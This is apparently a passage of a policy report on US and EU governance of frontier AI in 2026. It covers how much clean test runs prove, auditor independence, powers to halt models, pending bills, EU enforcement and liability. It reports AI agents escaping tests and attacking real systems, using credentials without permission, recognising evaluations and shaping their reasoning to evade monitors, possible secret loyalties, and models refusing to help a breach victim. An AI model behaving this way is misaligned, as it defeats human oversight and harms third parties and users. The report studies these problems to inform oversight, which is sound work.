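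| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses | Failures a day at Company A | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 4,320 | $12,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 | 65 | $800,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 4 | $12 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | Fewer than one | $120 million |

Although these are upper limits and the true rate may be far lower, an agency that must protect the public from a model has to plan for the rates it cannot exclude. A few hundred runs are enough to reject a model that fails one time in ten, but they provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. Company A's agents would still produce such a failure about four times a day.

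The calculation also overstates how much most real tests show, because their runs are not independent. Testers tend to write a few scenarios and repeat each one. If the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the model either always or never fails a given scenario, the tester has only ten independent observations. Passing all ten scenarios is compatible with a model that fails in 26% of all scenarios (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). To rule out such a high failure rate, the tester would need a wider variety of scenarios rather than more repetitions.

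Random testing is unlikely to catch some failures. A model with a secret loyalty might act on it only when a particular person gives an order, and a tester who doesn't know whose order to imitate could run the model three million times without triggering it. To find that kind of flaw, an auditor has to examine how the company trained the model and who had access to it.

### Models that recognise a test

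All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, at one setting the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51%.

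Tests provide less evidence when the model recognises them. If a model passes 300 tests but recognises half of them and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 150 show how it behaves when unaware of being tested. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate then doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises them all, the tester has learned only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. In 20,000 control runs by Apollo, Astra never falsified a label after reading that inaccurate data would cause harm. By the same rule, that should limit the failure rate to 0.015%. Apollo nonetheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed so much test awareness and Apollo had so little time.

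The 29.2% figure from AISI's simulations could instead overstate the danger if Astra attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. But a model that believes it is in a simulation can still do harm. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that part of their surroundings was simulated and then attacked real systems.

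Testers tell whether a model has recognised a test mostly by reading its reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow unusual rules when writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about a thousand tokens, Astra managed this 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out the sentence "this looks like a test", so counts of recognised tests are a minimum. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

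One way to make tests harder for models to recognize is to base them on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that coding agents had handled inside the company, cut each conversation off partway through, and had Astra continue it while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as using a credential without permission, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these replays, far below the rates Apollo saw.

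Only the developer has such records, so a government tester given access to the model alone cannot repeat the exercise. An auditor inside the company could choose the tasks, rerun the replay and check the monitor's judgements by hand.

### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the findings

Accounting shows what happens when an auditor depends on its client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect them. The White House accord has a committee of independent directors but no equivalent of the inspection board, and it does not stop a developer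 from buying other services from its auditor.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there with the state regulator and published it in 2013. For about half of 473 factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's hidden aims. That difference strengthens the case for independent auditors, because leniency is harder to detect when readings are hard to check.

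Auditors' dependence on their clients is worse in AI in one respect, because only six companies signed the accord. A firm that audits two of them and loses one has lost half of this business, and it can't easily find another frontier developer to audit. Some firms that sell audits also comment publicly on what the rules should be. They know the subject well, but stricter audit duties would bring them customers, at little expense if any firm could meet the duty with a checklist, so their comments deserve the same caution as a developer's opinion of its own safety.

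An examiner who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning at all, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators could stay at OpenAI only as long as the company let them. In both cases the group published uncomfortable findings, or OpenAI published them on its behalf, but neither group could have insisted on more time.

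Developers control publication more easily than any other part of the process. To its credit, OpenAI printed AISI's worst early figures in its own system card. But the card came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, and AISI's full report followed on 28 September, when customers had already been using the model for more than three weeks. OpenAI also amended the card on three later dates that month, removing one comparison chart and correcting some health scores. It logged these changes openly. Under the accord, an external auditor would report to a committee of the company's board, and the public might never learn that a report existed.

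Company A could meet every deadline in the accord and still go almost unexamined. Its chief executive could choose a friendly auditor in December, approve undemanding standards in January, and limit the auditor's contract to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons. Nobody would then check who can retrain the agents or whose orders they follow. The board committee would offer some protection only if he could not replace its members.

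Developers already pay for New York's oversight office, so the state has the means to do better. A legislature could let such an office collect the audit fees, assign auditors for fixed terms and receive their findings on the same day as the developer's board. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult at first, because few firms can do the work and some will already have contracts with the developer. The office could start by picking a few of the auditor's conclusions each year, without warning, and having a second team from CAISI or a rival firm repeat the work from the original logs.

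## Which institution can stop a system, and on what grounds

An auditor who finds that Company A's newest model is dangerous can warn the board and, under a better law, the state, but someone else must decide whether to switch the model off. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure and fines, and none clearly gives an official the power to stop a model because it is dangerous.

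Stopping a system can mean keeping a new model off the market, withdrawing one that customers already use, forbidding the developer to use a model internally, or halting its training. If Company A uses its newest model only in-house, a ban on release would not stop the model from doing work equivalent to that of 432,000 workers.

### The order that took Claude offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner,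 2026), Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

The government acted quickly, but Just Security, a legal affairs site, noted that it had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The concern turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

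According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on a section of a 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Export law governs the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge, but a customer who types a question into Claude never receives the model's parameters. A Harvard Law Review blog essay considers the theory that each answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, but objects that Commerce's letter targeted the models themselves and named no such items. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The negotiated settlement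 left the legal question open.

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. The order targeted foreigners and shut out Americans as a side effect, but it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. A similar order to Company A would leave most of its AI workforce running.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after talks with the administration. Such informal pressure is even harder to contest, because the company has no order to appeal. The senators also feared that sudden shutdowns would drive customers to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. They asked the administration to state its standards and legal powers, and to explain how a company could respond.

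Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Bullock (2026), writing from outside the industry in *Congress Should Do Something*, similarly argues that even if the order was justified, officials should not have had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes.

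### Seven candidates for the power

The entries in this table are judgements about American institutions.

| Institution | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Independence from the president | Independence from industry | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Low | Months or years | Poor outside a few committees | High when his opponents have a majority | Exposed to lobbying and campaign money | Courts, mainly on constitutional grounds |
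| Existing agency, such as Commerce | Moderate, through CAISI | Hours or days | Good | Low | Moderate | Depends on the statute |
| New independent board | Has to be built up | Days or weeks | Good | Moderate, if he cannot dismiss its members | Depends on whom it recruits | Hearing, then courts |
| National security officials | High in hacking and weapons | Hours | Very good | Very low | Moderate, since they also buy from developers | Weak, because the evidence is secret |
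| State governments | Low | Weeks or months | Poor | High | Varies | State and federal courts |
| Courts | Low without expert witnesses | Days for a temporary order, years for a final one | Moderate, through sealed filings | High | High | Higher courts |
| The developer | Highest | Minutes | Complete | Low under pressure | None | None |

The bodies that can act within hours all answer either to the president or to the company's chief executive, the two people best placed to misuse an AI workforce. The more independent bodies are slower and know less. A statute can address this by letting an official stop a system for a few weeks and having a judge decide whether the order stands.

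The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a five-member board, already works in roughly this way. It can order a reactor to shut immediately and hear the operator's objections afterwards. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years even though the reactors had no new fault. A board with similar powers over AI could act against Company A because its staff ignored alarms, without having to prove that the model was defective.

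A board protects less against the president than it once did. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly widened his power to dismiss agency heads, so Congress can't be sure that fixed terms will keep board members in office. A board also has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies it would regulate.

An institution with the power to stop a system needs enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation requirement would therefore hold only when CAISI could finish on time. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry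 of private assessors.

### What Congress considered in 2026

Members of Congress proposed giving the power to almost every candidate in the table. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main power | Who would hold it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Blocking a deployment that a verifier finds too dangerous | A court, at an attorney general's request | Sponsors introduced one part as the FRONTIER Act |
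| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Suspending a model for 45 or 90 days | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July) | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft (Senate, September) | Blocking a release | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Talks stalled |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate, September) | Switching off an uncontrollable system | The developer | One senator blocked it |
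| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Senate, September) | 45 days' access to models | A new AI Safety Board | One senator blocked it |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have made CAISI a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to license private verifiers. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends the draft as having "teeth" because a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but Bullock thinks it is unclear what would happen to a developer that shared its records and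 then ignored the verifier's advice.

The two sponsors returned in July with a narrower bill based on part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power to stop a system in any of the proposals. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how it would work:

- A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
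- The Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

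The Secretary could order any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to restrict development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could therefore stop Company A even if it had no customers. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to employ a verifier. Without customers, Company A would fall below the revenue threshold, so the company would have a duty to warn the Secretary but would not have to employ a verifier with the same duty.

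The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the June order on those grounds, though an administration could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Judges could strike down an unjustified order, but the bill's summary mentions no way to challenge a Secretary who takes no action against a company the president favours.

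*Catastrophic* means much the same as in the state laws, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill's strongest powers apply only to harms on this scale. It also points out that mandatory reports of escapes could teach a model to attempt them only when nobody is watching, which would look like success from outside. Like the state laws, the definition exempts lawful federal activity and may not cover a chief executive who tries to seize power by closely directing a loyal AI workforce. The Secretary might therefore have no grounds to stop him.

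Two bills focused on whether anyone could physically switch a system off. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report any model that sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction or hid an ability from monitoring, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill has a revenue threshold of $500 million, so it would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing.

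Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to build a similar switch but control it themselves. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the question, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Compute and revenue thresholds would answer Paul's objection. A more serious limitation of Kennedy's version is that a switch controlled by the developer helps against runaway agents but gives no protection if the developer's chief executive misuses the system.

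Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat whose office published the senators' letter in August, preferred to give officials time with a model before its release. His earlier Secure A.I. Development Act, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have given the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would have paid at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. For Company A, that minimum is about a hundredth of its daily chip costs. Warner's later bill proposed an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked that bill on 29 September, the day of the White House accord.

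Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block certain models, and override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns publicly. By the end of September the talks had stalled, according to Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

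### Whether federal law should replace state law

Several of these proposals include preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Congress had already rejected a cruder form of it in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, describes a bill that would repeal that order.

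The Great American AI Act would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but leave alone laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office expected it to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In return, the act offered the states federal duties similar to their own, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

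Much of the case for preemption rests on competence. Bullock opposes the draft as written, but still thinks that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to supervise technology this important to national security, and that it should start building this capacity before it needs it. Illinois will require audits by people with "demonstrated competence", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define competence, and the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. California can't force a developer to write a useful safety framework either. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complied with the law by publishing a cursory, general framework. A single federal rulebook would also spare developers from having to meet different states' definitions and deadlines.

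Opponents doubt that the federal rules would be as strong as the state laws they replaced. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI and 19 other organisations asked for binding standards written by the government and for states to remain free to add their own. States have also developed many of the ideas in AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories for different kinds of AI law, and Bullock notes that parts of the House draft copy California's SB 53 almost word for word.

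Three years is a long time to preempt state rules on AI development, since the best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. If a new danger appeared in the first year and Congress did nothing, the states could not respond with rules of their own. Preemption would also take this power from state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, and this matters most if the danger comes from the president.

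Much depends on how broadly judges would read the words "specifically regulating", which Bullock has not found in any earlier preemption law. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports if they replaced only the state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this and preserves general laws, rules on deployment and protections for children. But it would stop states from adding duties on audits, transparency and incident reports even if Commerce enforced its own rules weakly. Congress could reduce that risk by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force and ending it if Commerce stopped enforcing them.

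### After the midterms

Cruz said in September that any committee vote on his bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, observes that members want stricter rules but that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard has become possible.

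The president's veto also affects who would get the power to stop a system. He is more likely to sign a bill that gives it to one of his cabinet secretaries, as both July bills do, than one that creates a board he cannot control. Democrats who distrust him may then insist on short-lived orders, court review and a continuing role for the states.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the statutory power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Congress is still debating a similar power. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, far more than any of the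 American state laws allows.

Developers can challenge the European Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and the Commission does not answer to the American president, though he can threaten Europe with tariffs. But the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. If Company A runs its agents in Texas and sells nothing in Europe, the Commission has little power over it.

The break-ins of 2026 will test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests.

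Their argument rests on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This helps OpenAI because one of the models involved was a prototype that it never intended to release. The exemption is weaker for a model that customers can already buy. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did leave the simulation, but nobody intended them to, so both sides can cite the definition.

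The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. If the companies' lawyers win anyway, the Commission will be able to withdraw a product from European customers but will have no authority over the stage before sale, when the known break-ins occurred.

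### Asking a judge to halt development

Others have asked the courts directly to halt AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June and filed a motion for a halt in September. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Neither case had stopped a developer by early December.

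California's unfair competition law lets a judge forbid a business practice without a new statute. The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that resources an organisation diverted to fight it can sometimes count. The executives' warnings help to show that the danger is foreseeable, but not which of the companies' actions is unfair. A judge would then have to define "most advanced", enforce that definition at five companies, and accept that their competitors could continue.

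A court is better suited to a narrower request, such as an order that one company stop running one model until an expert has examined a specific fault. The court could also appoint someone to check that the company complies. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has the power to demand.

### When developers stop themselves

OpenAI has also imposed a pause and shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on its own initiative. By November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to customers. A developer can make such a decision faster than any official, with better information, and without having to prove anything to anyone.

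A company that pauses its own system can end the pause whenever it likes. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before its agents began to get out again. A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to pause together may face antitrust risk.

Governments could make voluntary pauses more dependable without taking them over. They could require safety frameworks to state which events will stop a model and who outside the project must approve a restart. At Company A, at least one person who can stop the agents should be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

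### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose that an official is considering a 90-day order to shut down Company A's newest model. The company's 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day, so leaving them idle for 90 days would waste $864 million, and lost sales might bring the total to $1.5 billion. If the model causes a disaster, the harm will be $100 billion. The order would avert 60% of that harm, because a rival might release a similar model or a thief might already have a copy. If p is the chance of disaster without the order, the order pays when:

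p × 0.6 × $100 billion > $1.5 billion

p > 1.5 ÷ 60 = 2.5%

All of these figures are invented, and changing any one of them moves the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Chance of harm above which blocking pays |
|---|---|
| As first assumed | 2.5% |
| Harm of $1 trillion | 0.25% |
| Harm of $10 billion | 25% |
| Blocking averts only 10%, because a rival soon catches up | 15% |
| Delay costs $15 billion, because hospitals and businesses depend on the model | 25% |

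Under the House bills, private verifiers would make a similar judgement. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act keeps that test. The same comparison suggests that a full shutdown can cost more than it saves for the smaller disasters these bills cover. If the harm is $1 billion, the legal minimum for property damage, an order that averts 60% of it saves at most $600 million, which cannot justify a delay that costs $1.5 billion. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million in such calculations, so fifty deaths come to about $650 million. For harms of this size, an official should start with a cheaper restriction, such as cutting the model off from the internet.

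If Company A ignored the order for 90 days, it would save $1.5 billion and pay at most $900 million in fines under the FRONTIER Act, which sets a maximum of $10 million a day for one violation. The Act therefore depends heavily on its criminal penalties for wilful violations. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would bring the fine to $1.8 billion, which is more than the company would save.

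The calculation omits several things that could change the decision:

- A delay only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to repair the model or strengthen defences.
- The company pays for the delay, but strangers would suffer most of the disaster, so the company's own threshold will be much higher than the public's.
- Defenders lose the model too. The senators' letter notes that the victim of the July break-in had to use a Chinese model to investigate it, because American ones refused to help.
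- Some losses, such as the end of free elections, have no sensible price and no remedy afterwards.
- Officials can abuse the power. If using it adds one chance in a thousand of an abuse that costs the country $1 trillion, the expected cost rises by $1 billion and the threshold from 2.5% to about 4.2%.

The last item depends on which institution gives the order, so a government can lower its threshold by choosing an institution that is harder to abuse.

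Nobody can measure whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 2% or 3%, so the result often depends on who has to prove what. American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. If the Secretary had to prove in this way that a disaster would happen, he could act only when its probability was above 50%, twenty times the break-even point. He should instead have to show that the risk probably exceeds a stated level. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this standard by requiring a "foreseeable, material risk", but it does not say how large a risk must be to count as material.

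The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, which makes sense for a model already in public use. A developer can never prove that its model is harmless, since even 300,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a low failure rate. An official who could block a model until its developer proved it safe could therefore block it indefinitely, or block only the models of companies the president disliked. But the developer has the logs, the model and the staff who understand it, so a court should be able to assume that any evidence the company refuses to hand over would hurt its case.

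For an unreleased model, the burden of proof should instead fall on the company, which should have to make its case before it expands the model's use beyond a small trial. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, partly because nobody else has the data. Officials would likewise have almost no evidence of their own if Company A wanted to run 432,000 worker-equivalents on a model that no outsider had examined.

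## How responsibility and liability are divided between developers and the state

An AI model may hurt someone even after its developer has persuaded an official that it is safe enough. The law then has to determine who should have prevented the harm and who pays for it. Legal scholars often start from Guido Calabresi's 1970 idea that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a frontier model, that is usually the developer, which has the logs and the staff and can shut the model down. But the developer also profits from risks that fall on other people, so government has to do some of the work of preventing harm.

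### Who should do what

Government should set the level of acceptable risk, because most of the people a disaster would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. American aviation rules require catastrophic faults in an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and the manufacturer works out how to achieve that. California's SB 53 lets the developer set the level. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking that law by launching a coding model without following the safety framework OpenAI had written for itself.

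Developers and the state should both test powerful AI models, because only the developer can examine every version during training and only government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The developer should pay for both kinds of testing, as a cost of making the product.

The developer controls its own servers, passwords and hiring, so it should secure the model's parameters. But no company can reliably keep out a determined foreign intelligence service by itself, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that protection at that level would need help from national security agencies. Those agencies should set minimum standards, share what they know about attackers and help vet staff in sensitive posts. A president could misuse vetting to remove employees who might refuse him, so staff need a right of appeal to someone he does not control.

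Customers, along with developers and the government, help control how people use a model. The developer can spot patterns across millions of accounts and suspend an account in seconds, while a customer such as a bank that rents AI agents knows what those agents are supposed to be doing. The government defines and prosecutes crimes. Developers would have to read everyone's conversations if they were required to prevent every misuse, but they would have little reason to look for misuse if they had no duty at all.

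When something goes wrong, the developer should stop the agents, because it can act within minutes. Officials should warn other victims and lead the investigation. If accurate, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows why those tasks shouldn't be left to the company. It accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

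The developer should be the first to compensate victims, followed by its insurers, then other developers, and finally taxpayers, who should cover only what is left. If taxpayers paid first, the developer would keep the profits from taking risks while the public bore the losses.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose Company A's agents escape from an internal test and disable the records of a hospital chain, which loses $300 million. Software has no legal personality, so the chain has to sue Company A rather than the agents.

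Under the law of negligence, the hospital must prove that Company A owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the harm, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of it. If better isolation of the test would have cut the chance of the $300 million loss by one percentage point, it was worth $3 million. A company that could have bought it for $1 million was negligent. If it would have cost $5 million, the company could skip it and owe nothing.

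AI agents make carelessness harder to prove. If a human employee hacks a hospital to finish an assignment, the employer can be liable even if every manager was careful. If an agent does the same, the hospital has to find a person who made a careless decision, because courts have generally treated software as a tool and the rule for employees does not clearly extend to agents. A company that replaces staff with agents may therefore reduce its liability for the same work. Legislatures could close this gap by making companies liable for what their agents do, as they are for their employees.

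The hospital's claim also depends on the kind of loss it suffered. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence when the victim had no prior relationship with the negligent party. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles suburb. The same rule could block claims over cyberattacks, because victims often lose only money and time.

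Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In product liability, which is one form of strict liability, the claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the harm. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT is defective under the usual tests because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. These tests apply to a product as it leaves the maker's control. Company A never released its model, so the hospital would have to argue that running such agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. People who use explosives must pay for the damage they cause however careful they were, but courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

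A statutory duty of care lets the legislature choose the standard and decide who can enforce it. The Senate draft and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, both included one. Such a law can cover internal use and financial losses, and an attorney general can enforce it before anyone suffers harm. Victims gain little unless the law also lets them sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

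| What happened | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity | Statutory duty of reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A skipped a cheap precaution | Hospital can win | No claim, because the model never left the company | Hospital wins if a court accepts the category | Officials can win a penalty, the hospital only if the statute lets it sue |
| Company A took every reasonable precaution | Hospital loses | No claim | Hospital wins if a court accepts the category | Officials and hospital both lose |
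| An agent that Company A sold to a customer did the damage through a design fault | Hospital can win if careless design or testing caused the fault | Hospital can win if a court treats AI as a product | Hospital probably loses | Depends on how careful Company A was |

### The states' cases against OpenAI

Lawsuits by ten states against OpenAI test most of these theories, and all were at an early stage in December 2026. Florida filed its suit on 1 June. Four of its ten counts allege unfair or deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally.

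Florida's best evidence that OpenAI was careless may be the company's own plans. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google announcement by a day, cut months of planned safety testing to about a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that more testing would have seemed unreasonable.

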